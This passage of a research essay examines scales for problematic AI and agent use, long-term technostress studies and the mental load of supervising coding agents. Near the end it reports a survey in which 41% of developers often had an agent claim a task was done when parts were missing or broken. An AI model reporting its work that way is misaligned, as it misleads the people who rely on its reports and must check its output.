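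Sun and colleagues wrote partly in response, and they call their subject "problematic use" to avoid presuming a disorder. They used *latent profile analysis*, which groups people with similar answers without a cut-off chosen in advance. They found four groups in each of their two samples, and the highest-scoring group contained 5% to 10% of people. Symptoms such as withdrawal, tolerance and conflict were central to the network of correlations between items, as they are in gaming disorder. Sun and colleagues conclude that problematic AI use has addiction-like features and resembles a type of gaming disorder in which people play to escape distress.

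None of this establishes impairment. The method would produce a highest-scoring group from almost any questionnaire, and nobody clinically assessed the people in this group. Their resemblance to problem gamers is less surprising because the items come from the gaming criteria. Sun and colleagues cite perceived risk, discomfort and insecurity about technology among the signs of distress and impairment, but these are mostly attitudes. The most direct item on impairment, about serious problems at school or work, had the lowest average score of the nine.

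Their 5% to 10% also combines two countries with very different rates. In the second sample, 109 of 726 Americans (15%) were in the highest group, compared with 31 of 700 Chinese respondents (4%). According to the abstract, the scale is stable across nationality, but the detailed results support only partial measurement invariance, because the researchers had to let four of the nine items work differently in the two countries. Some of the gap could therefore come from Americans and Chinese respondents reading the questions differently.

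Shen and colleagues responded to the objection with people's own accounts. They analysed 334 Reddit entries about addictive chatbot use and found reports of conflict and relapse that match Griffiths' components. They distinguish three types: escapist roleplay, pseudosocial companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes". This is good evidence that some people experience a loss of control, but it can't show how many, because the researchers searched for posts with words such as "addiction" and "hooked". Their data also end in April 2025, and none of the three types describes people who delegate work.

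Surveys have also found links with harm. Vasiliu describes a study of 2,602 ChatGPT users in Vietnam in which compulsive use was linked to anxiety, burnout and disturbed sleep. In a study of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe, those with more severe addiction scores had worse academic results. But students may turn to AI because they are already struggling. A study that followed Chinese adolescents over time supports this explanation, since anxiety and depression predicted later AI dependence, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression.

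The objection therefore holds against the scales, but it doesn't show that nobody is being harmed. Shen and colleagues make the fair point that failing to diagnose real problems also hurts people. To settle the matter, researchers would have to interview high and low scorers clinically, follow them for a year or more, and collect evidence of impairment from outside the questionnaire, such as sick leave.

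### Engagement and addiction

An activity can fill someone's thoughts and hours without harming them, as a thesis may for a doctoral student. In 2007, John Charlton and Ian Danforth distinguished high engagement from addiction in computer games. In their data, both addicted and highly engaged players thought about the game all the time, played more and felt a buzz. Researchers call these signs *peripheral* criteria. Conflict, withdrawal and relapse marked addiction and are called *core* criteria.

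The largest recent test, *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026), analysed answers from 190,335 school students in 40 countries. A model with salience and tolerance as a separate, peripheral factor fitted better than a single-factor model in most regions, although the overall improvement was tiny (a CFI of 0.981 against 0.978). A more informative result is that core symptoms had weak associations with psychological problems, poor sleep and lower life satisfaction, while peripheral symptoms had almost none.

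A single total score mixes peripheral and core items. Suppose a scale has two peripheral items followed by four core items, each scored from 1 to 5. An enthusiast who answers 5, 5, 2, 2, 2 and 2 scores 18, and so does a person in trouble who answers 2, 2, 4, 4, 3 and 3. Averaging only the core items gives 2.0 for the enthusiast and 3.5 for the person in trouble.

Studies of AI users point to the same mixture. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who use chatbots at least weekly. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent on AI, but even they, as a group, scored on the "disagree" side of every existing dependence scale. Among the dependence items, the median answers of those who agreed they were dependent and those who didn't differed most on becoming "fully absorbed", which is a sign of engagement. Both groups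 had the lowest possible median on being unable to bear losing access.

Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales miss what young adults mean by dependence, which is constant use, saving effort and handing over their thinking. The scales may still measure addiction correctly, because someone can rely on AI for every decision without any addiction symptoms. Either way, the question "Are you dependent on AI?" and a dependence scale will identify different people. The two groups differed in how often they used a chatbot, but not clearly in how long a session lasted.

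### What heavy users of agents describe

Most of the research above is about chatbots, and the evidence on compulsive use of agents is largely testimony. Quentin Rousseau, co-founder of the software company Rootly, couldn't sleep for months after he switched to coding with agents, and a doctor eventually prescribed sleep medication, according to Axios' *AI agents are scrambling power users' brains*. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described spending 16 hours a day giving commands to agents. He gets nervous when he has unused allowance near the end of the month, and hurries to use it up.

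The software developer Armin Ronacher did not sleep when he first got hooked on Claude, and he spent two months "excessively prompting the thing". *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (2026) quotes him saying that he felt great about tools that he then never used or that didn't work as he had thought. He noticed only afterwards that the pleasure of building the tools was separate from their value.

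Rousseau told Axios that AI agents "operate like slot machines." Sometimes a prompt produces working code, and sometimes the agent fails badly. Steve Yegge, a veteran developer and blogger, makes the same comparison in LeadDev's *AI coding is addictive. Engineers are paying the price* (2026), saying that each prompt brings a random reward. Gamblers do persist when rewards are unpredictable. One commenter in the article describes a version of chasing losses, in which people spend more tokens to win back what they have lost.

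The comparison with slot machines is limited because an agent's results depend partly on the instructions, and the code may be worth far more than it cost. Slot machine players lose money on average, whatever their skill. A developer who sends one more prompt after a failure may therefore be making a reasonable choice.

The technical lead Rebecca Koniahgari told LeadDev that programmers used to stop when they got stuck, had to wait for a colleague's review, or ran out of energy. With AI, every problem has "an immediate next step", so a session continues until the person decides to end it. This explanation doesn't rely on a comparison with gambling. If she is right, some of what looks like compulsion comes from losing the pauses that used to end the working day. She recommends setting a goal and a fixed end time before opening the tool.

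These accounts come mostly from founders and well-known enthusiasts, whom journalists chose for their striking stories. Axios itself notes that serious programmers pulled all-nighters long before agents. The accounts can't show how common the problem is, but Rousseau describes the kind of impairment that Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues found missing from the research. It's unclear how much of his sleeplessness came from the agents and how much from running a company.

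The developers' testimony also fits poorly with the leading explanation of problematic AI use. Sun and colleagues link such use to emotional vulnerability, and among the Chinese adolescents, poor mental health was linked to dependence through using AI for escape or company, but not through using it to get things done. The developers describe excitement about getting things done, so findings about students who talk to chatbots when they are sad may apply poorly to engineers who can't stop working with agents.

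### Scoring a worker whose job requires the agent

Two invented developers illustrate how an addiction scale, the PUGenAIS-9, works with agents. Marta maintains payment software for a company that gave her the work of two people because agents had made her faster. She stops at six and sleeps well. Leo runs a start-up. He resolves to stop at eleven every night but is still launching agents at two, and he has given up football. Both answer the scale's nine questions honestly, counting agents as generative AI.

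| Criterion, in paraphrase | Marta | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation: hard not to use it while doing other things | Yes. Small fixes by hand take too long for her targets | Yes |
| Tolerance: dissatisfied because of wanting more time with it | Yes. Her usage limit runs out in mid-afternoon | No. He has all the time with it he wants |
| Withdrawal: insecure without access | Yes. An outage puts her behind | No. He is never without it |
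| Persistence: tried to cut down and failed | Yes. Deadlines ended her weekly day of manual coding | Yes |
| Escape: uses it to forget problems | No | No |
| Problems: distracted at work by thinking about it | Yes. In meetings she wonders whether her agents have stopped | No. Thinking about agents is his work |
| Deception: hides use from others | No | Yes. His partner thinks he answers email |
| Displacement: neglects hobbies or sport | No | Yes |
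| Conflict: serious problems at school or work | No | No. The company is growing |

Sun and colleagues use graded answers, but if a researcher instead applied the rule for Internet Gaming Disorder, which requires five of nine criteria, Marta would count as a problem user with five and Leo would not with four. Yet all of Marta's "yes" answers describe her workload. An accountant could give similar answers about accounting software during tax season without being addicted to it.

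The nine items miss Leo's case because of the form the harm takes. The conflict item covers school and work, where his habit looks like dedication. None of the items mentions sleep, although Meerkerk's older scale does, and lost sleep is the harm that heavy users of agents report most often. Someone who never goes without agents can't show withdrawal. Failed attempts to cut down are probably the best sign of compulsion, but a developer whose manager overruled her attempt would give the same answer to that item as one who gave in.

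Better items would separate what the person wants to do from what the job requires. Respondents could rate "I start new agent tasks late at night even when nothing depends on them" or "I go to bed later than I planned because of an agent". For withdrawal, a researcher could ask about restlessness during an agent outage on a free day, when the outage has no consequences for the person. Nobody has validated such items for agents, and they may not form a scale.

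The LLM-D12's instrumental dependency subscale has a different weakness. Four of its six items are about making decisions, but people who work with coding agents make most of the planning decisions and hand over the execution, as Anthropic found in Claude Code sessions. On the six-point scale, a developer who designs everything confidently and lets agents write all the code might answer 2 to the four decision items and 4 to the other two, which are about feeling rewarded and losing track of time. Her average would be 2.67, almost the same as the Spanish sample's 2.68. If she forgot how to write code over the next year, she would have no reason to change her answers to the four decision items.

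### Reported use and logged use

Researchers often cite a correlation between scores on an AI scale and time spent using AI as evidence that the scale is valid. For example, people who scored higher on the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale tended to spend more time using ChatGPT. Studies of earlier devices give reason to distrust this evidence when people estimate their own usage time.

In *Do smartphone usage scales predict behavior?* (2019), David Ellis and colleagues compared smartphone use and addiction scales with records from Apple's Screen Time, which logs how people use their iPhones. The scales correlated poorly with the records, though simple estimates of time and questions about habit correlated somewhat better than questions about addiction. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use* (2021), Douglas Parry and colleagues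 pooled 106 results. People's estimates of their use correlated with logged use at about 0.38 (14% shared variance), and scales of problematic use at about 0.25 (6%).

The second result means that researchers can't infer long hours from a high addiction score. It doesn't by itself show that the scales are bad, since Marta may well use agents for longer than Leo. Studies that measure both hours and addiction by questionnaire may find a link because people who worry about their use overestimate it.

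Yankouskaya and colleagues asked people how many hours a week they spent with language models. Nearly half said one to five, mostly in short, purposeful exchanges. Hours of use are harder to interpret for people whose agents run overnight, whether the hours are estimated or logged.

Logs could record failed attempts to stop, which questionnaires measure badly. At noon, a developer could enter the time they plan to finish, and the software could record only whether they sent any prompts after that time. If Leo planned to stop at 11 p.m. on 20 evenings and sent prompts after that on 17 of them, his failure rate would be 85%. Marta's might be near zero. The rate would need checking against other evidence, because a real emergency can also lead to late prompts, and a developer could avoid failures by entering a very late time, such as 3 a.m.

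### What a positive screen would mean

Employers and clinics may want to use such a scale for screening, to pick out people who need a closer look. Suppose 5% of a company's 2,000 employees use agents compulsively, which is the low end of the range Sun and colleagues reported for their highest-scoring group. Suppose also that the scale's sensitivity is 85% and its specificity is 90%. Both figures are higher than those in the earlier cut-off example, and no AI scale has been shown to reach them.

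Of the 100 compulsive users, 85 score above the cut-off. Of the 1,900 others, 10% also do, which is 190 people. In total, 275 people screen positive, and only 85 of them, or about 31%, are true cases. In general, with prevalence $p$, sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$, the share of true cases among those who screen positive is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)} = \frac{0.85 \times 0.05}{0.85 \times 0.05 + 0.10 \times 0.95} \approx 0.31$$

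A positive result would justify a conversation, but not a diagnosis or a note in someone's personnel file. A negative result is more reliable, since only 15 of the 1,725 people below the cut-off are compulsive users.

Jobs like Marta's lead to more false positives, because their ordinary demands push healthy people above the cut-off. If specificity fell to 70% in a company where everyone has to use agents, 570 healthy employees would screen positive along with the 85 true cases, and only 13% of the positive results would be correct.

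The same errors distort estimates of how common the problem is. In the first example, 275 of 2,000 people, or 13.75%, are above the cut-off, nearly three times the true 5%. With $f$ as the share above the cut-off, a researcher who knows the error rates can correct for them:

$$p = \frac{f + c - 1}{s + c - 1} = \frac{0.1375 + 0.90 - 1}{0.85 + 0.90 - 1} = 0.05$$

In the survey of students in Zimbabwe, 32.7% scored in the addictive range. If the questionnaire had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%, the true share of addicted students would be about 30%. With the same sensitivity and a specificity of 70%, it would be about 5%. To measure the specificity and find out which estimate is closer, researchers would first need an accepted way to decide who is addicted to AI.

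## What long-term studies of email, smartphones and telework found

Employers want to know whether someone who scores high for strain or dependence is likely to be worse off next year, and a questionnaire that people answer once can't tell them. Most technostress research consists of such questionnaires. *Technostress and employee well-being* (Mansuroğlu and Smith, 2026) reviewed 201 studies with 218,637 participants, and only 18 of the studies followed people over time. An earlier review, *How Are Techno-Stressors Associated with Mental Health and Work Outcomes?* (Borle, Reichel and colleagues, 2021), classed 20 of 21 studies as cross-sectional, meaning that they measured everything at one point in time. Sixteen of the 21 used convenience samples, made up of whoever was easy to recruit.

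Both reviews found that people who report more overload and invasion also report more strain and exhaustion. Borle and colleagues warn that the measures of stressors and outcomes may overlap considerably. For example, someone who agrees that technology takes time away from their family will probably also report conflict between work and family, because the two questions are nearly the same.

Measuring the outcome later doesn't by itself show what caused it. Borle and colleagues describe a study of 8,019 workers by Goetz and Boehm (2020) in which techno-insecurity predicted poorer health at a later date. They list age, job position, working hours and several other factors that the study took into account, but not earlier health. A worker with a chronic illness may fear for their job in the first survey and still be ill in the second, even if the fear did no harm.

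### The cross-lagged panel model

The usual remedy is to measure both variables at least twice. In a *cross-lagged panel model*, with $x$ as technostress and $y$ as exhaustion,

$$y_2 = a\,y_1 + b\,x_1 + e$$

The subscripts are the survey waves, and $e$ is everything else that affects later exhaustion. The coefficient $a$ is how strongly exhaustion carries over from one wave to the next. The effect of interest is $b$, which shows whether, among people who were equally exhausted at the start, those with more technostress ended up more exhausted. A second equation swaps $x$ and $y$ to test whether exhaustion predicts later technostress.

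For standardised variables, $b$ depends on only three correlations:

$$b = \frac{r_{x_1y_2} - r_{x_1y_1}\,r_{y_1y_2}}{1 - r_{x_1y_1}^2}$$

Imagine a company where technostress has no effect on exhaustion at all. Some people are usually tired and some usually rested, the usually tired also tend to find technology stressful, and everyone has better and worse weeks. Exhaustion in January and July correlates at 0.60. Technostress and exhaustion correlate at 0.45 on the same day, when mood affects both answers, and at 0.36 six months apart. The formula gives

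$$b = \frac{0.36 - 0.45 \times 0.60}{1 - 0.45^2} = \frac{0.09}{0.80} \approx 0.11$$

With 500 respondents, this would be statistically significant, and a paper might report that technostress causes exhaustion.

The false effect arises because one measurement of exhaustion doesn't fully capture a person's usual level. Suppose two colleagues both score 3 on exhaustion in January, one with a technostress score of 4.5 and the other with 1.5. Since technostress and exhaustion are correlated, the first colleague is probably usually tired and has had a good week, while the second is probably usually rested and has had a bad one. By July, both have returned to their usual levels, so the first is more exhausted, and the gap appears in the model as an effect of technostress.

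### Thirteen burnout studies, analysed again

Sorjonen, Melin and colleagues (2025), in *Questionable prospective effects on burnout and exhaustion*, tested how often this might have happened. They took 23 published effects from 13 studies that used the cross-lagged model, with samples of 142 to 2,235 people. None of the studies were about technology, but some of their predictors, such as job insecurity, organisational demands and conflict between work and family, resemble technostress items.

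They didn't have the original data, so they simulated data with the same sample sizes and correlations. This is only a minor weakness, because standardised effects in such models depend only on the correlations. They then fitted the usual model and three others.

One of these models reversed the order of time, predicting the first measurement of burnout from the second. If depression increases burnout, then among people who end up equally burned out, the more depressed ones should have started lower, so the effect should become negative. Another model tested whether depressed people's burnout rose more, without matching people on their starting level. The last model included no effects between the predictor and burnout, only stable differences between people and influences that the two measures shared on the same day.

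The first three rows of numbers in the table come from these simulations. The last two are invented, and the first of those two is the company where technostress has no effect.

| Data | Usual model | Time reversed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if the predictor does harm | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Depression and burnout, 542 people | 0.15 | 0.52 | −0.25 |
| Work-to-family conflict and exhaustion, 2,235 people | 0.08 | 0.33 | −0.16 |
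| Job insecurity and exhaustion, 1,314 people | 0.04 | 0.08 | −0.03 |
| Invented: technostress has no effect | 0.11 | 0.27 | −0.10 |
| Invented: technostress has an effect of 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.24 | −0.09 |

The estimates in the published studies have the same pattern of positive and negative signs as those for the company where nothing happens. On the change model, depression would even appear to protect people from burnout, which Sorjonen and colleagues don't believe. The model without any effects fitted well in all 23 cases. Sorjonen and colleagues found one possible exception, a study of 142 students in which good grades predicted less burnout. The results for rude treatment at work, from a sample of 155, also didn't clearly contradict one another, but both samples are small.

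The last row of the table describes an invented company where technostress does raise later exhaustion and nobody has a usual level of exhaustion to return to. July's exhaustion is 0.6 times January's plus 0.1 times January's technostress plus chance, and the same-day correlation is again 0.45. The reversed and change models give almost the same figures as for the company without that effect. Sorjonen and colleagues acknowledge that a real effect can have the same sign in both directions of time, and that a good fit doesn't prove the absence of effects. Their reanalysis shows that these studies can't tell a small effect from none, so recommendations based on them have little support, but it doesn't show that job demands are harmless.

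### Comparing people with themselves

A third wave helps to tell the two invented companies apart. Where people have a usual level, exhaustion in the first and third waves still correlates at 0.60. Where they don't, the correlation fades to a little over 0.4. The *random-intercept cross-lagged panel model* uses this kind of information to split each score into parts:

$$y_{it} = m_t + u_i + w_{it}$$

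Here $m_t$ is the average of all respondents at wave $t$, $u_i$ is how far person $i$ usually is from that average (the random intercept), and $w_{it}$ is how far the person is from their own usual level at that wave. Technostress is split in the same way. The model estimates cross-lagged effects only among the deviations from people's own usual levels, to test whether someone who has more technostress than usual in January is more exhausted than usual in July.

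This removes the two colleagues' usual levels from the comparison, but not temporary conditions that last longer than the gap between waves. Suppose a difficult product launch keeps a team under pressure from December to August. Both scores will be above normal in January and in July, and the model may again estimate an effect of one on the other. Sorjonen, Nilsonne and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious effects in random-intercept cross-lagged panel models*, found such false effects in simulations where a lasting state influenced both variables. They also reanalysed data on self-esteem and problematic eating from 1,856 Dutch teenagers and found increases, decreases or no effect, depending on the analysis.

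### Four years of calls and emails in Sweden

The largest long-term study of technology demands covered here used a simpler design. *Repeated exposure to high ICT demands at work* (Stadin, Nordin and colleagues, 2019) analysed the Swedish Longitudinal Occupational Survey of Health (SLOSH), which sends employees a questionnaire every two years. It included 4,468 people who had rated their health as good in 2006 or 2008. They reported how stressed they were by things such as "too many calls and emails", constant interruptions and faulty equipment, and answered again two years later. Two years after that, they rated their health again.

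Stadin and colleagues counted demands as high if the score was above the median of 3.00 on a five-point scale. Demands were high both times for 30% of the sample and low both times for 44%. People with high demands both times had 1.34 times the odds of reporting less than good health at the end, compared with those with low demands both times (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.70). The estimate is adjusted for age, sex, social position, smoking, exercise, weight, job strain and support at work. If 10 in 100 people with repeatedly low demands reported less than good health, an odds ratio of 1.34 would mean about 13 in 100 with repeatedly high demands did.

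People with high demands at only one of the two surveys had no increased risk (the odds ratio was 1.01 if demands were high only at the first survey and 0.93 if only at the second). Stadin and colleagues suggest that the harm either passes quickly or requires continued exposure. Another possibility is that two high scores are better than one at identifying people who are always inclined to feel stressed.

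Excluding people who started in poor health doesn't fully rule this out. "Good" health included both "quite good" and "very good", and someone who answered "quite good" needed to drop only one step to count as a new case. If stressed employees were more likely to start at "quite good", more of them would become new cases even if the emails had no effect on their health. Some employees may also have become ill between the first and second surveys and found calls and emails harder to bear as a result.

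The increased risk was statistically significant only in men, with an odds ratio of 1.53 (1.09 to 2.16), against 1.17 (0.85 to 1.62) in women. The women's result doesn't rule out a higher risk, and the two confidence intervals overlap so much that a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. The paper reports a significant difference between the sexes ($p$ = 0.043 in the full model), but much of that difference may come from people whose demands became high only at the second survey. In that group, the odds ratio was 1.37 for men and 0.64 for women, and neither was significant.

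### Cortisol and burnout in a Munich hospital

In *Prospective associations of technostress at work, burnout symptoms, hair cortisol*, Kaltenegger, Marques and colleagues (2024) measured stress in the body as well as by questionnaire. The Munich researchers recruited new employees of a university hospital and examined them when they were hired, after six months and after twelve. Most hadn't started the job at the first examination, so the analysis used only the later two. It covered 238 people, with an average age of 28.5.

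The questionnaire asked about interruptions by electronic messages, multitasking and information overload. Technostress at six months had a standardised effect of 0.08 on burnout symptoms at twelve months, which was not statistically significant. Someone one standard deviation higher on technostress would score about 0.06 points higher on a five-point burnout scale. But the team had planned the sample to detect effects of about 0.18, so the study could easily have missed an effect of 0.08. General work stress, measured as demands relative to control over one's work, didn't predict burnout either.

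The researchers also measured the stress hormone cortisol in the centimetre of hair nearest the scalp, which grows in about a month. Employees with more technostress had less cortisol six months later ($\beta$ = −0.16, $p$ = 0.003), the opposite of what readers might expect.

Kaltenegger and colleagues offer two conflicting explanations. After long periods of stress, the body may produce less cortisol than normal, so a low value would be a sign of harm. Or the staff may have seen interruptions as a normal and manageable part of hospital work, so that those who reported more of them were physiologically less stressed. A high technostress score would indicate harm under the first explanation and coping under the second. Anyone who uses hair cortisol to measure strain, as in the study of remote workers mentioned earlier, needs to justify, before seeing the data, whether high or low values indicate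 strain.

The cortisol finding is also fragile. Only 161 people gave hair at the last examination, so software estimated roughly a third of the values for the 238 people in the analysis. Average cortisol doubled between the two examinations, from 4.79 to 9.56 picograms per milligram. That may partly reflect the season, since levels in this sample were higher in summer and autumn, when the last examination took place. The association with technostress still remained after adjustment for season.

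The team also tested blood for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, and found that technostress had no effect on it. More inflammation predicted more hair cortisol six months later, and more cortisol predicted slightly less inflammation, but these effects don't involve technology.

### When strain comes first

Neither exhaustion nor cortisol predicted later technostress in Munich, but surveys of people who worked from home during the pandemic suggest that strain can affect later stressors. Camacho and Barrios (2022), in *Teleworking and technostress*, surveyed people twice after a lockdown had forced them to telework. Work overload and conflict between work and home were associated with strain, and people under more strain were less satisfied with telework and thought they performed worse. Strain in the first survey predicted stressors in the second.

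Fatigue could raise the overload score in two ways. A tired person may work more slowly, fall behind and then have too much to do, or the same inbox may feel larger to them. Only the first involves a change in the work. Camacho and Barrios describe the effect as cumulative, which fits a vicious circle, but two surveys can't show whether the cycle repeats.

*The Workaholism–Technostress Interplay* (2023) measured *workaholism*, a compulsion to work that people may bring to the technology. Workaholism includes constant thoughts about the job and distress when one can't do it. The study surveyed Italian workers in April and July 2021 and measured technostress with overload, invasion and complexity items from the Technostress Creators scale. Workaholism in April predicted technostress in July ($\beta$ = 0.25, $p$ = 0.049), but technostress did not significantly predict later workaholism ($\beta$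 = 0.08, $p$ = 0.22).

One significant and one non-significant result don't show that the influence runs only one way. The first only just reached significance, and the paper doesn't test whether 0.25 and 0.08 differ. Some of its other figures can't be right as printed, such as a test statistic of 6.90 beside a $p$-value of 0.18. The paper also cites an earlier study that found the opposite order, with compulsive internet use predicting later compulsive work.

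Still, the result could plausibly explain Leo, the founder who can't stop launching agents at night. He may have worked until two in the morning before agents existed. If so, a high technostress score would show that he is at risk, but taking the agents away wouldn't remove the risk.

### Control over one's own work

Černe, Bunjak and colleagues (2025), in *(Techno)stress and subsequent burnout*, surveyed 198 employees in four waves, more than in any of these other studies. Everyone in the analysis answered every time, giving 792 observations. Technostress was associated with job stress and subsequent burnout, and the effect on burnout was weaker among people with more autonomy in their jobs.

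People who delegate to agents often have a lot of autonomy. Nadia, the developer who checks her agents during films, could leave every question until morning. But workers don't always use their freedom to rest. Borle and colleagues cite the "autonomy paradox" that Mazmanian and colleagues described in users of mobile devices. Being able to work anywhere gave people more control at first, but they later felt that they had to work everywhere. Leadership that gives employees more say can also have mixed effects. A study by Bauwens and colleagues (2021), summarised by Mansuroğlu and Smith, found that it weakened the link between invasion and exhaustion but increased feelings of overload.

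Černe and colleagues' finding is therefore a reason to measure autonomy alongside technostress, preferably by asking both whether people have autonomy and whether they use it. For agents, the survey items could be "I can decide when to answer my agents" and "In practice, I answer them straight away".

### Nights, weeks and an experiment

Surveys months apart can miss harm that comes and goes within a day. In *diary studies*, people answer a few questions every day, and researchers compare each person's good and bad days. Lanaj, Johnson and Barnes (2014), in *Beginning the Workday Yet Already Depleted?*, did this with 82 managers and then with 161 employees in various jobs. After nights when people used their smartphones more for work, they slept less, felt more depleted in the morning and were less engaged in their work that day. Smartphones had an effect beyond that of computers, tablets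 and television.

This finding fits the usual account of techno-invasion better than any of the panel surveys do. Stable differences between people can't explain it, because each person is compared with themselves. But a crisis at work could still cause both the late messages and the bad night, and someone who can't sleep may also reach for the phone.

An experiment can address these objections because the researcher decides how much people use the technology, whatever kind of day they are having. Kushlev and Dunn (2015), in *Checking Email Less Frequently Reduces Stress*, asked 124 adults to check their email only three times a day for one week and as often as they liked for another. The order of the weeks was random. People reported less daily stress in the week with the limit, and on less stressful days they also felt better in other ways.

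The participants knew which week they were in, so their questionnaire answers may partly reflect an expectation that fewer emails would make them calmer. A two-week experiment also can't show whether the benefit lasts or prevents burnout. But on whether frequent checking causes stress, this small experiment is better evidence than four years of Swedish questionnaires. Sorjonen and colleagues likewise recommend randomised trials for drawing causal conclusions.

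The same design would work for agents with some changes. Developers could check their agents at three fixed times a day in one week and respond to every notification in the other. Limiting checks might make people anxious about idle agents, or it might lead them to write fuller instructions so that the agents ask fewer questions. Researchers would need to record the amount of finished work as well as stress, because a developer who is calmer but far behind may be more stressed the following week.

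### How large the effects are

The long-term effects of technology stressors on health are small where researchers have found them. The Swedish odds ratio of 1.34 becomes a correlation of about 0.08 under a common conversion, which matches the non-significant effect on burnout in Munich. Correlations can be much larger in surveys where people answer everything in one sitting. In the US survey by Fischer and colleagues, the Technostress Creators scale explained a third of the variation in exhaustion, which corresponds to a correlation of nearly 0.6.

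The two figures measure different things, since a cross-lagged effect covers only the exhaustion that earlier exhaustion doesn't predict. Someone whose exhaustion was caused by technology years ago and has stayed constant adds to the correlation but not to the cross-lagged effect. Still, an employer who reads that technostress "explains a third of exhaustion" shouldn't expect this year's scores to predict next year's burnout.

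Small effects need large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.08, a study needs about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{0.08}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}200$$

people who complete every wave. The Italian panel had 113. If agents strain people about as much as email did, a survey of 200 developers will probably find nothing, and the ones that do find something will tend to exaggerate it. Agents may of course cause more strain than email, in which case smaller studies would do.

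### Who is still there at the end

In Italy, 718 people answered the first survey and 113 of them also answered the second, a loss of 84%. Those who stayed and those who left had similar technostress and workaholism at the start. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show what happened to people afterwards, and someone who burned out between the surveys would have had little reason to answer the second. The Swedish study included only people who were employed at every survey, so it left out anyone who had stopped working because of poor health.

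Suppose a company surveys 200 developers when it introduces agents, and 40 of them (20%) have severe strain. A year later, half of those 40 have left the company or gone back to coding by hand, and so have 10% of the others. That leaves 20 strained developers among 164 agent users, so the measured rate falls from 20% to 12% although nobody has recovered. Researchers should therefore keep surveying people who stop using agents and record why they stopped, since stopping may itself be the harm the study was meant to detect.

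### Questionnaires that age

Researchers running a long study also have to ask the same questions for years while the technology changes. The Swedish items refer to calls, emails and "computers and other equipment". In 2008, the survey's item on being available for work was split into one for working hours and one for leisure time, so the scores from 2006 and 2008 are not averages of the same items. The 2012 survey omitted the scale, so Stadin and colleagues could use that year only to follow up people's health. When their paper appeared in 2019, its measurements of technology demands were about ten years old.

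Events can change the meaning of a survey item even when its wording stays the same. *Social Support as Technostress Inhibitor* used one survey from before the pandemic and one from during it. For someone who had started working from home in between, agreeing that technology invades their personal life meant something different the second time. Researchers also disagree about whether some of the old stressors still matter. Mansuroğlu and Smith cite work by Issa (2022) arguing that techno-uncertainty is obsolete and that "techno-unpredictability" has replaced it.

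Survey items about agents go out of date sooner than items about earlier technologies. In spring, a developer may answer "How often do you approve an agent's actions?" with "constantly" because the agent requests approval before every command. By autumn, a new version may request approval only once an hour, and the developer will answer "rarely", which lowers the score even though the amount of code to check has tripled. Items that describe the demand, such as "I have to judge work that I did not see being done", should last longer than items that describe a product's features. When researchers have to change an item, they can include the old and new versions in one wave and use the overlap to link the scores.

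### Following people who use agents

Research on agents has begun to cover longer periods, but it uses different measures. The activity logs that He and colleagues analysed span more than two years but do not record exhaustion. The two-stage survey of employees and their supervisors covered AI in general, and careers rather than health. Neither can show whether people sleep worse in the months after they take on another agent.

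A study that could do so would need at least three waves to separate people's usual levels from changes. The waves should be weeks rather than years apart because the tools change so quickly. Researchers could start before a company introduces agents and record people's exhaustion, workload and working habits, including workaholism. If the company introduces agents to one team at a time, researchers could randomize the order and use the teams still waiting as a comparison. Such a study would also identify people like Leo, whose late nights began before the agents arrived.

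## Strain from supervising agents

Most of the long-term studies measured exhaustion or general health, which usually change over months, but supervising agents may tire people within an afternoon. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have examined this kind of supervision since long before coding agents existed, mostly in control rooms and cockpits.

### Watching a machine work

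In a 1992 book on remotely operated robots, the engineer Thomas Sheridan described *supervisory control*, in which a person instructs an automated system, monitors it while it does the task, and takes over when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that this can be harder than doing the task oneself, because designers automate the parts they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator.

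A chemical plant operator may have little to do for hours, then have minutes to find out what has gone wrong in a process they haven't been running. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this as the "out-of-the-loop" problem. People who supervise automation have to work out what state the system is in before they can judge it.

Developers who supervise agents have the same problem. Plant operators know what a pressure gauge should read, but developers have no similar instrument to show whether 300 lines of code do what they intended. Developers may also have no quiet hours, because when several agents are running, one of them finishes a task or asks a question every few minutes. *Supervision load* is the mental effort of instructing, monitoring, checking and correcting agents.

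### From the instruction to the decision

A developer who delegates a task goes through six steps: specifying, waiting, switching, checking, correcting and deciding whether to accept the result. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents about many of these steps in August and September 2026.

In Long and colleagues' Microsoft interviews, developers did a good deal of *specifying* before they launched anything. They split up the work, listed the relevant files and wrote down constraints, and nine of the 14 had built reusable instruction files. Developers have to deal later with whatever they leave out, because the model often fills the gaps itself, as *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) points out. Of Wu and colleagues' respondents, 38% said they do a task by hand when guiding and correcting the agent would take more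 effort.

The interviewees filled their waiting time by starting another agent, which led to more switching instead of rest. Long and colleagues later recruited 16 other developers to test a tool. Of these, 14 found it mentally taxing to switch between sessions, and 15 had trouble reconstructing why an agent had made its decisions.

People rate checking as the hardest step. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written, and 57% said the same about not knowing whether the output was correct and complete. Agents' own reports are not enough to establish this, since 41% of respondents often had an agent say it was done when parts were missing or broken.

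*Correcting* mostly means bringing the agent back to the task. Developers stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked for (51%). Some corrections mean starting over, and 37% of developers often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused.

*Deciding* happens at the end of a task and whenever the agent asks for permission to run a command. To decide well, the person has to keep the agent's goal, plan and earlier actions in mind, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). People who face one request after another tend to stop reading them closely, which lowers their load but leads them to accept requests uncritically.

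### Several agents at once

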